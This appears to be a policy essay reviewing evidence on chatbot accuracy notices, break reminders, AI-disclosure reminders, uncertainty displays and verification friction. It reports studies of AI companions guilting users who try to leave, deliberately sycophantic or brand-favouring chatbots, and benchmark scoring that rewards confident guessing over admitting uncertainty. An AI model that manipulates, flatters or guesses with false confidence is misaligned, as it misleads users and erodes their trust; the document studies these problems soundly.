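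A browser warning has two advantages over a permanent line such as "AI can make mistakes" under a chat window: it appears only when the browser has detected a problem, and it blocks the page until the user decides whether to continue. The browser studies are therefore good evidence for selective warnings that interrupt people, but rather poor evidence for the kind of notice in the bill that New York's legislature passed.

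### Standing notices in chatbots

Legislators need to know whether a notice makes people accept fewer wrong answers. The most favourable result from a direct test is in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). The researchers gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test, then showed them advice from GPT-4o that was right about half the time and let them answer again. For one group of about 100, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it. When the advice differed from a person's first answer, people who saw the reminder accepted wrong advice 44% of the time, compared with 56% without it, and right advice 71% of the time, compared with 66%. The difference for wrong advice is borderline, and the difference for right advice could easily be chance. The study measures appropriate reliance by dividing the acceptance rate for right advice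 by the rate for wrong advice. This ratio was 1.62 with the reminder and 1.17 without it, a statistically significant difference.

This is the pattern a good notice should produce, and opponents of mandates ought to take it seriously, but it is fragile. The same reminder did not improve the ratio when people estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar, and final accuracy on the logic questions did not differ significantly between groups. Participants saw the reminder only four times, after working out their own answer, which many ChatGPT users never do. Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would survive long use. They also cite a classroom experiment in which a disclaimer reduced students' reliance on a chatbot's wrong advice. Even if the effect lasted, it would be modest. If a user and an assistant disagreed 100 times and the assistant was right 90 times, the reminder would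 prevent the user from accepting about one wrong answer, at the rates in the logic test.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested wording much closer to what ChatGPT displays. They asked 186 medical students to choose between two diagnoses in three cases, then showed them feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. Students changed 15.9% of diagnoses with a prominent notice and 15.3% without one. The title somewhat overstates this result. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so a change of diagnosis was not necessarily a mistake, and students changed so few diagnoses that a notice had little room to reduce the number. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out that a notice halves the odds of a change or more than doubles them.

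Other experiments find that a warning can lower people's trust in AI without making it less persuasive. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) gave participants a misleading article written by AI. A simple disclaimer had no effect. A stronger message, designed to reduce trust in AI-generated information, did so but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on participants' reasoning. Correcting the article's specific claims afterwards was more effective, but a standing notice can't easily do this because someone has to know which claims are false.

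Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, found the same gap in a larger experiment. In it, 2,610 people each discussed a real dispute from their own life with a chatbot instructed to treat their behavior as justified. Some saw no label, while others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first stated that the chatbot was AI, the second warned that it might validate them even when they were wrong, and the third added that such validation had harmed people's relationships and well-being. The two stronger banners slightly reduced trust in the chatbot and willingness to use it again. None of the three measurably changed how far people thought they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologize or make amends. The experiment was large enough to rule out big effects, but some small ones remain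 possible. One explanation the paper offers is that flattery works by making people feel understood, and the banners didn't change that feeling.

Studies that measure only opinions are less useful here. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues told some of 508 participants that a chatbot's training data were uncertain, and found no significant effect on how credible they thought its information about sunscreen was. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short texts with disclaimers in various positions and found that position made no significant difference. A few respondents took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty. The risk that disclaimers increase trust is real, but a sample this small gives little support for it. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for those who saw one in bold, so a firm would learn very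 little by asking its users whether a notice had helped them.

Notices may matter more to firms than these results suggest. In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, O'Donnell quotes MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who thinks dropping medical disclaimers makes people worry less about false advice and use the product more. If he is right, a mandate would at least stop firms from competing by removing warnings. A medical disclaimer also appears only with medical answers, so people see it less often than a notice on every answer and have more reason to think it applies to them. That makes it a better candidate for a legal requirement, although Kıyak and colleagues' result gives no assurance that it would work.

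### Break reminders

Unlike an accuracy notice, a break reminder gives a clear instruction that the user can follow at once, but the user may not want to. Online casinos have shown similar messages for years. *Testing Normative and Self-Appraisal Feedback in an Online Slot-Machine Pop-Up in a Real-World Setting* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) examined one that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games on a slot machine. Only 0.67% of players who saw a plain message stopped. A fuller message, which compared them with other players and addressed common false beliefs about gambling, raised this to 1.39%.

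Screen-time prompts have a similar record on social media. According to internal TikTok documents that NPR reported in 2024, the company tested a tool that prompted teenagers after an hour of use and let them continue by entering a passcode. Their average time on the app fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107. Some heavy users may have benefited more, but the average fell so little that any large benefit was probably limited to very few of the teenagers.

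Chatbot users might respond differently from gamblers or TikTok users, because a conversation has natural places to stop. The states that require break reminders adopted them before there was evidence either way. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature by its technology commission, JCOTS, notes that there is still little causal evidence connecting chatbots' design features with emotional harm across the population, and describes the available policy solutions as untested. It still recommends legislation, arguing that some of the harms are extreme and that waiting for science delayed action on social media. This is a reasonable argument for acting early, but it is a better argument for measures that produce evidence than for a pop-up whose effects nobody records.

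A companion app's replies can also undermine its break reminders. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit of six major companion apps, five of which responded to users' goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. These replies significantly increased engagement. A firm could display the required break reminder and then have its character plead with users who tried to leave. A law against such pleading would support the reminder and might achieve more than the reminder alone.

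The same paper cites a study that assigned 183 people to spend 21 days either chatting with an AI companion or playing word games. A follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming, which complicates the case for treating chatbots as addictive. Most people may not need a reminder to stop, and Chalkidis and Søgaard expect those who do to ignore it. Oduro (2026), in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, proposes that chatbots become less intense as a session goes on. That would change the conversation itself, so it would affect even users who dismiss every pop-up.

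### Reminders that the user is talking to an AI

All twelve state laws on companion chatbots are based on the assumption that people benefit from knowing they are talking to software. This does help someone who has mistaken a chatbot for a person, but few users seem to have made that mistake. Researchers at the research institute Data & Society spent more than a year interviewing people about chatbots and emotional support, and found that participants generally knew they were not talking to a human. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) likewise found that people attached emotional significance to these conversations despite knowing what they were talking to.

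Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that the reminders could do harm, in an opinion paper summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They say people often confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so will not judge them or gossip about them, and confiding increases attachment. A reminder might therefore strengthen the attachment that legislators want to weaken. It might also hurt people who are already isolated, by making them think about the fact that the one thing that makes them feel supported is not a person. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) expressed a similar feeling, saying, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI". In the most extreme cases, Campos-Castillo fears that reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

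Users who already know that a chatbot is not human learn nothing new from a reminder. This weakens the first part of the argument, because it limits the reminder's power to increase confiding as well as its power to reduce attachment. The second part survives this objection, because a reminder of a familiar fact can still be painful to someone in distress. But neither part rests on a trial of the reminders. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, in which a banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on trust, willingness to return or how understood people felt. That counts against large effects in either direction, but participants had only one short conversation about a dispute, and the reported results include no measure of distress. Lonely people in long relationships with a chatbot might react quite differently.

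Others accept much of this criticism and still want reminders. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) finds that people who disclosed more to a chatbot companion tended to have lower well-being. It recommends that systems which invite such disclosure make clear that they have no feelings and cannot replace human care. Oduro thinks telling people they are talking to a machine is not the most effective protection, but she would replace the one-time notice with regular messages about the system's limits, the risks to mental health and the signs of dependence. These would give users information that many lack.

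The main disagreement is about timing. Oduro wants reminders during emotionally heavy exchanges. Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions*, also suggest that legislators consider confining reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, though they acknowledge that disclosure can increase trust and confiding, particularly among socially anxious people. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders are most likely to hurt in those conversations, and want research on when to pause them. Statutes that set a timer satisfy neither side, because three hours may run out during a word game or a crisis. An experiment could vary the wording and timing of reminders and record distress, confiding and time spent, although it would need clinical supervision and could not ethically leave people in crisis without help. Michigan State University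 (2026) reports that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want studies of this kind, covering the phrasing of reminders and their effect on emotional dependence.

### What a notice can be expected to do

A notice is most useful to someone who does not yet know what it says, such as a child or a person opening an assistant for the first time. For everyone else, a general accuracy notice will most likely reduce the acceptance of wrong answers slightly or not at all. Even a small effect can be worth having, because displaying a sentence costs a firm almost nothing and, as Brewer and colleagues point out about tobacco, a policy that barely affects one person can matter across a population. But notices take some of users' attention, and putting several on one screen makes each easier to ignore.

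More specific notices look more promising. In one study from Blanchard and colleagues' review, people who were told where an AI system tended to fail became better at catching its errors in three kinds of task. A warning that an assistant sometimes invents court cases would have given Graciela Dela Torre, from the Nippon Life case, something definite to look up. Firms would have to keep such warnings current, because models improve quickly and people who see warnings about faults that no longer exist learn to ignore later ones.

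A notice should not become a defence for the firm that displays it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Blanchard and colleagues discuss, a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. A legislature that requires a notice could add that displaying it does not reduce a firm's liability for what the assistant says. The present evidence could justify requiring a short notice at first use and warnings about specific known weaknesses, but it gives little reason to assume that either will stop an experienced user from accepting a wrong answer.

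## Showing how uncertain an answer is

Unlike a fixed notice, an uncertainty display can change with the answer. It helps only if low confidence ratings fall mainly on wrong answers and people respond to them sensibly. Engineers can check the ratings against an answer key. Testing how people respond takes experiments, and the results of those have been less encouraging.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

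A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and it calculates a probability for each possible next token. The first way to get a confidence figure is to use those probabilities. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions, read off the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, and rescaled them to add up to one. If the rescaled probability of C was 0.46, the model's confidence in C was 46%. Short trivia answers have no such letter, so the researchers showed a newer model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the confidence figure.

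Token probabilities take almost no extra computation because the model already produces them. However, they measure how predictable the wording is, not how likely the answer is to be true. A model may look uncertain because it splits its probability between "clot" and "embolism" when either word would be right, or it may assign high probability to every word of a false sentence.

A firm can also have the model output a confidence score with its answer. This adds only a few words and works with any model, but the score is just more generated text. Steyvers and colleagues cite research in which such scores were less accurate than token probabilities.

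The third method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. Such disagreement shows that the model is guessing. But when they asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", all ten attempts gave 2 or 3, although the right answer is 1. A repeated mistake can look like confidence. Asking ten times also takes about ten times as much computing as asking once, and software must judge whether differently worded answers mean the same thing.

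The last method uses a separate estimator, usually a smaller model trained on thousands of answers that people have marked right or wrong. It costs little to run, but the marking is expensive, and the firm may have to repeat it whenever the main model changes. The estimator will probably do worst on kinds of question missing from its training. Firms can also combine methods, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) presents a suite of scorers that includes such combinations.

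All four methods work best on a short answer containing one fact. A reply about chest pain may contain twenty claims, some much more certain than others, and Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) argue in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* that a single score hides this variation. It is also unclear what a single score should mean. If a reply makes ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so either percentage could accurately label the reply.

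Scoring each claim separately avoids that ambiguity, but software then has to split the reply into claims, find the same claim in differently worded samples, and work out which claims depend on others. It also has to estimate which claims matter most, since an error in a dose is worse than an error in the year a drug came to market. No method scores a claim that the reply leaves out.

### Why calibration is not enough

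Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) · |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

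Here n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total. The Brier score works on single answers instead. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Lower scores are better on both measures. In an invented example, System A labels 100 answers "90%", of which 80 are right, and another 100 answers "60%", of which 60 are right. The first group has a gap of 0.10 and the second has none, so the calibration error is 0.05. System B gives the same 200 answers but labels them all "70%". Since 140 of the 200 are right, its calibration error is 0, a perfect score, but users can't use the labels to tell right answers from wrong ones because every answer has the same label.

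A's Brier score is slightly better than B's, at 0.205 against 0.210. In A's first group, the 80 right answers each contribute 0.1², or 0.01, and the 20 wrong ones each contribute 0.9², or 0.81, for a total of 17. The second group adds 24, and dividing the sum of 41 by the 200 answers gives 0.205. If A relabelled its first group "80%", its calibration error would also be 0 and its Brier score would fall to 0.200.

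A rule that requires only calibration would therefore reward an uninformative label. A limit on the Brier score would not fully solve this, because the score also depends on how often the assistant is right. An assistant that gets 99 of 100 answers right and labels each one "99%" has an excellent score of about 0.01, but its labels don't help users identify the wrong answer.

The rule also needs a measure of discrimination, meaning how well the labels separate right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. If ties count as half, System A scores about 0.62 and System B scores exactly 0.5.

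### How well calibrated the models are

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions and asked for the probability that each answer was right. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were most overconfident on hard questions, such as logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%. All but the smallest model were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

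To vary difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers also had the models guess how long someone of a given age and sex would live, and give the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers compared these figures with the real chances from official life tables. For the one-year margin, the models' stated chance averaged 34.2%, when the real figure was 9.6%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had an average calibration error of 0.037 on this task, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models.

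The newest models in the study date from 2025, and assistants have improved so much since then that the averages may no longer hold. The pattern is more likely to last. People show it too, and Michael and colleagues explain that it appears whenever confidence changes little with difficulty. A firm could therefore report a good average for an assistant that is too confident on hard medical questions. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) found that calibration also varies with model size and question format, so results from multiple-choice questions may not hold in ordinary conversation.

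Part of the problem is how the industry scores models. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, reviewed ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests that firms use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. When "I don't know" earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right still earns 0.1 points on average. A model that always guesses will therefore outrank an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain, and a firm that trains for a high rank will end up with a model that guesses. Web search reduces errors but leaves this incentive in place, because when the search finds nothing, a guess still scores higher on average than "I don't know".

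Training may add to the pressure. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate a model's answers often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, and the model learns to sound confident. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) describes one method firms can use to train models to express uncertainty faithfully, so the obstacle seems to be at least partly commercial.

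Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring on existing benchmarks. The instructions would set a confidence threshold t, and the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds t. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, so a model with probability p of being right scores p − 9(1 − p) points on average by answering, which is above zero only when p is above 0.9. An auditor can run the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model declines to answer when it should, without asking it for a percentage.

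This test suits regulation because it matches a choice users face. The 0.9 threshold fits someone for whom acting on a wrong answer is nine times as harmful as not getting a right one. Kalai and colleagues think it is generally impractical to match the penalty to real harms, because these vary by user and use. A regulator could still set a high threshold for a few subjects, such as drug doses.

### What people do with the information

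Even when a model's internal confidence is informative, users may never learn of it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models systematically failed to convey their uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 people to read answers with explanations from three now-old models and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The models' own confidence scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for people's estimates. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

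The researchers then looked at cases where the explanation's wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") matched the model's internal confidence. People's estimates became better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better. However, in the experiments where participants also answered the questions themselves, their answers were no more accurate. They kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

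In an earlier experiment, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the US eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and let them look for answers anywhere they liked. Most participants saw replies from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight. For one group, half the replies began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". This first-person hedging reduced agreement with the system from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal phrases such as "It's unclear, but" had smaller effects that could be due to chance.

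This improved people's decisions, but it is weaker evidence for uncertainty displays than it looks, because Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge. A hedge therefore carried no information about whether the answer was right. The gain probably came from general caution, since people in the first-person group caught more of the system's errors than the control group even when the wrong answer had no hedge. In that respect the phrases worked more like a well-placed notice. Hedges that reflected how likely an answer was to be wrong might do better. Participants who saw the phrases also became less willing to use the system, which gives firms a reason not to add them.

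People with no AI did best, at 74.2%, but that result depends on the assistant being wrong half the time. If it were right 90 times in 100 and people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would get about 83 answers right with the unhedged assistant and about 77 without AI. First-person hedging would save them from one or two of the assistant's ten wrong answers.

Later trials compared other designs. Bo and colleagues, whose plain reminder to verify had some success on logic questions, also tried highlighting in pink or red the words that GPT-4o had given a low probability. People accepted wrong advice less often, but they seem to have accepted right advice less often too. They also rated the highlighted advice less accurate and less helpful than the ordinary version.

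Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight medical questions and an assistant that answered four of them correctly. One group saw a single uncertainty score, another saw a diagram of the argument with a score for each step, and a third saw a heat map of uncertain words. A fourth saw no uncertainty information. None of the displays improved accuracy. People who saw the diagram checked less, opening links in 32% of cases compared with 56% in the group without a display. The heat map increased agreement with the assistant from 67% to 73%, possibly because people assumed unmarked words were safe. To test what current methods produce, the researchers did not select for good scores, so the scores may be as much at fault as the displays.

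Each cell in the table gives the figure without the display, then with it. The figures from Bo and colleagues cover only cases where the person's first answer differed from the assistant's.

| Display | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedge (Kim and colleagues) | 67% → 52% | 89% → 90% | 64% → 73% |
| Impersonal hedge (Kim and colleagues) | 67% → 60% | 89% → 89% | 64% → 68% |
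| Highlighted words, logic questions (Bo and colleagues) | 56% → 38% | 66% → 52% | No significant change |
| Single score (Villavicencio and colleagues) | 52% → 55% | 83% → 77% | 66% → 62% |
| Score for each step (Villavicencio and colleagues) | 52% → 52% | 83% → 82% | 66% → 65% |
| Heat map of words (Villavicencio and colleagues) | 52% → 57% | 83% → 89% | 66% → 65% |

Only the first-person hedge clearly led to better decisions. Bo and colleagues' highlighting did not improve people's final answers, but a regulator who looked only at overreliance would rank it first, because it produced the largest fall in wrong answers accepted. Acceptance of right answers fell by nearly as much. That second fall could be chance, but so could the improvement in the balance between right and wrong answers accepted.

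### Percentages, words, highlights and links

In the largest comparison of formats, *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. The answer carried a high or low confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent confidence bubble, source icons, source icons with a sentence about confidence, or nothing. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence signal 3.77 and those with a low-confidence signal 3.62. Differences between formats were small too, although people trusted plain labels and source icons slightly more than percentages.

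Nobody had to act on the answers, so the experiment measured impressions rather than reliance. Those impressions still show that people need a lot of help telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated right answers 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63, even though the wrong answer about the drug gave daily doses of up to 7,400 mg, about three times the maximum in the right answer.

Percentages look precise, and most of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred them, but the interviewees disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer ("you double-checked, you verified"). A person who understands "85%" that way will check less than someone who sees a 15%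 chance of error. A firm that displays a percentage would at least have to explain what it means.

Words are easier to read than numbers but less exact. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) examines how models and people diverge in their use of phrases like "very likely". Phrases that mean nearly the same thing can also have different effects, as "I'm not sure" and "It's unclear" did on Kim and colleagues' participants. Steyvers and colleagues' three-step scale is more promising, because people's confidence rose and fell with it as intended. A firm could tie each phrase to a range of tested accuracy and check that users understand it roughly that way.

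Unlike a single label, highlights can show which part of a long answer is doubtful. But the versions that researchers have tested mark unpredictable words, and users need to know which claims are unreliable. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees suggested putting the parts to fact-check in bold, which is closer to what users need.

Source links give people a way to check an answer, though they don't show how certain it is. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 US users, reviewing the sources was among the most common ways of checking an answer, and asking the chatbot for its confidence was among the least common. Links can also reassure people who never open them. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants reported using the linked sources in about two-thirds of cases but opened a link in only about one-third. One participant assumed that an answer was right if the link's title agreed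 with it.

### What a workable requirement could say

These results do not justify requiring a percentage on every answer. Kim and colleagues warned regulators against blanket requirements until there was more research, and the newer trials give no reason to ignore them. A narrower rule could cover factual answers on subjects such as medicine and law. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 79% of users thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health and 77% about legal matters, compared with 42% for role-play and games. When a provider's tests show that such a claim is likely to be unreliable, the assistant would have to say so in plain words next to the claim and suggest what to do. For Scott Winters's question about his groin, it might have said, "I'm not sure this is harmless, and a doctor can check for a clot."

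Such a rule would have to limit how often the mark appears on right answers, and this becomes harder as assistants improve. In a hypothetical example, the mark appears on half of all wrong answers and a tenth of right ones. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, 1,000 answers include 50 wrong ones, of which 25 are marked, and 950 right ones, of which 95 are marked. About one mark in five then indicates an error. If the assistant is right 99% of the time, the figure drops to about one in twenty, and people will soon learn to ignore the mark, as they do with other frequent false alarms.

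The provider would therefore need to report calibration and discrimination separately for each subject, on hard questions as well as easy ones, and repeat the tests for each major new model. System B would fail the discrimination test, as would any provider that tried to comply by hedging every answer. The provider would then have to show in a trial that users accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting too many right ones. The rule should let the provider choose the method, because the four methods differ in cost and reliability and will keep changing. It should also let the assistant decline to answer when the provider has no signal that passes the tests.

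These experiments have not yet shown that any display would pass all three tests. A regulator could begin by requiring firms to run the tests and publish the results, and require a display only for subjects where one has worked.

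## Verification steps and delays

People can ignore an uncertainty display, but a verification step or a delay slows them down. Researchers call such features cognitive forcing functions when they are meant to interrupt a snap judgment and make people reason about the decision. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors work through checklists, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or have to rule out an alternative.

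Research on AI advice mostly uses three kinds of friction. Users have to give their own answer before they see the AI's, press a button to request the advice, or wait for it. If ChatGPT had worked this way, Scott Winters, the pastor with the blood clot, might have had to write down what he thought was wrong with his groin, click to see the answer, or wait 30 seconds. None of these would have made him open a medical source. They help only if the user thinks of something that conflicts with the advice, and Winters may not have known that a clot was possible.

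### The first experiment on AI advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) introduced forcing functions to research on AI advice. The researchers showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavor. A simulated AI suggested swaps and gave reasons, but on a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the right ingredient. Some participants saw the suggestions immediately. Others faced one of three forcing functions: they had to choose their own swap first, press a button to see the suggestions, or wait 30 seconds for them. A comparison group had no AI.

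| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice about which ingredient to remove | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Overreliance fell substantially, with no measurable difference among the three forcing functions. But when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so by a rough calculation, forcing functions lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when it was right. This suggests that they replaced some overreliance with underreliance, as some uncertainty displays did.

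Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, although the average ratings differed little. On a five-point scale, willingness to use the system frequently averaged 3.62 with forcing functions and 3.78 without, a gap that could be chance. People did find the forcing functions clearly more complex. Participants who liked or trusted the system more also tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. Customer satisfaction therefore doesn't show whether a forcing function works.

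The benefits varied with participants' "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of completely correct swaps from 2% to 11% among people who scored high on this trait, and from 3% to 6% among the rest, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. On the easier task of finding the ingredient to remove, both groups improved by similar amounts. A mandate might well give the most help to people who enjoy effortful thinking, but these results don't show that it would help only them.

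The 30-second wait also relied on a false message. The screen read "AI is processing the image", although the suggestion was ready from the start. A regulator could hardly require firms to display such a message. People who knew that the law required the wait might get annoyed or look at something else, and the experiment doesn't show whether an honest delay would work as well.

### Friction on some questions only

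Making everyone think harder about every question wastes effort on questions that don't need it. Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, tried adding friction only where users seemed to know more than the AI. They gave 100 people a short quiz on four subjects, then multiple-choice questions with a button to show an AI's answer. About half the participants were in a friction group, and had to press a second button in any subject where they had beaten the AI's score. Next to that button was a reminder of how they and the AI compared, such as 3 out of 10 for the AI and 4 for the user in mathematics.

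The friction group looked at the AI's answers less often, and their accuracy was about the same as the other group's. The largest difference was in US foreign policy, where they got 46% right compared with 40%, and even that could be due to chance. Collins and colleagues see this as encouraging, because people worked more independently without a measurable loss of accuracy. But the design combined an extra click with useful information in the form of scores, and some participants said the scores had put them off asking, so the click itself may have had little effect.

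People in the friction group also consulted the AI less than the other group did on biology, where nobody encountered friction. The AI was right about 90% of the time in that subject, so no participant outperformed it and the second button never appeared. They may have inferred from the reminders in other subjects that the AI was weak in biology too, or become more confident in themselves. Their biology accuracy was 67%, the same as the other group's, so the spillover did no visible harm, although they were making less use of an AI that was much more accurate than they were. A rule that adds friction only to medical questions could also change how people use an assistant for everything else, and a regulator that tested only the medical answers would miss this.

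This study used an old AI model that was deliberately made worse in two subjects. Few people would beat a current assistant on a school-level quiz, so a trigger that requires the user to know more than the AI would rarely fire. The users who most need protection, such as patients and people without lawyers, would almost never set it off.

### Newer trials

Later trials give forcing functions less support than the 2021 experiment did. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, such as flattery and favoring particular brands. A separate program monitored the conversation and could warn users through an animated dog. Without warnings, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. With a simple warning at the moment of manipulation, they followed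 53.7%. When the warning also required a written reply, they followed 63.0%, which was not reliably different from either of the other rates. Groups of about 30 people are too small to prove that the written reply was useless or harmful, but the trial gives regulators no reason to require one. Briefing people about the tactics beforehand did not significantly reduce how often they followed manipulative recommendations, with or without a required reply.

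The same paper describes a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues, in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies using biased AI recommendations. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people assign to language models, cites research suggesting that forcing functions can make automation bias worse.

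Many AI assistants now list the steps they intend to take before a long task, so that users can correct misunderstandings early. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested questions meant to make users examine these plans. For each of five writing tasks, 214 people reviewed a plan and the draft based on it, and three of the plans contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind one of the steps, a second had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed, and a third did both. A control group just pressed "Proceed".

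People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, significantly fewer than the group that considered what might go wrong, but not significantly fewer than the group that pressed "Proceed". The result is less clear after the paper's statistical adjustment for differences between participants, which gives the people who looked for assumptions lower odds of accurate feedback than the control group. Participants' opinions were again a poor guide, since they rated doing both exercises as more helpful than looking for assumptions alone, though doing both did not lead to better decisions. The abstract's conclusion that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is true only as a ranking of the options, and it doesn't justify requiring any of them.

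Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite two other experiments that help explain why requiring extra effort often fails. Across five studies with 731 participants, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. De Jong and colleagues (2025) gave people partial solutions to finish. These reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked better. People seem to check when checking takes little effort, so a verification step should make the relevant evidence easy to reach. For Winters's question, a link to the paragraph about groin and leg pain on a health service's page about clots would probably have been more useful than a blank box for his own thoughts.

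Supporters of friction want much more of it than these results justify. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that fluent answers lead people to stop thinking too soon, and describes deliberate friction as a technical prerequisite for governing AI. The paper does not test friction, but it usefully distinguishes the effort of reasoning from the effort of dealing with a cluttered or slow interface.

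### Six ways to slow a chatbot down

Chen and Gero's experiment shows how easily one kind of effort becomes the other. Each of their 24 participants wrote one paragraph with each of the six chatbots that had built-in friction, one with an ordinary chatbot and one without AI. The paragraphs were 50 to 80 words long, on subjects such as nuclear power and universal basic income. In the table, ownership is how strongly participants felt that the text was theirs, on a five-point scale. Workload is how much higher their scores were on a standard questionnaire than with the ordinary chatbot.

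| Design | How it works | Mechanism | Ownership | Added workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | Replies at once | None | 2.00 | n/a |
| Think Multiplier | Prompts need at least 20 words, and the reply is about half as long at most | Eliciting contribution | 3.92 | 5.73 |
| User Echo | Users draft their own answer before the chatbot replies | Eliciting contribution | 3.04 | 2.13 |
| Hold Reveal | The reply is readable only while users hold down four keys | Restricting access | 3.00 | 4.55 |
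| Timer Lockout | A slider reveals the reply for 15 seconds at a time | Restricting access | 3.21 | 5.65 |
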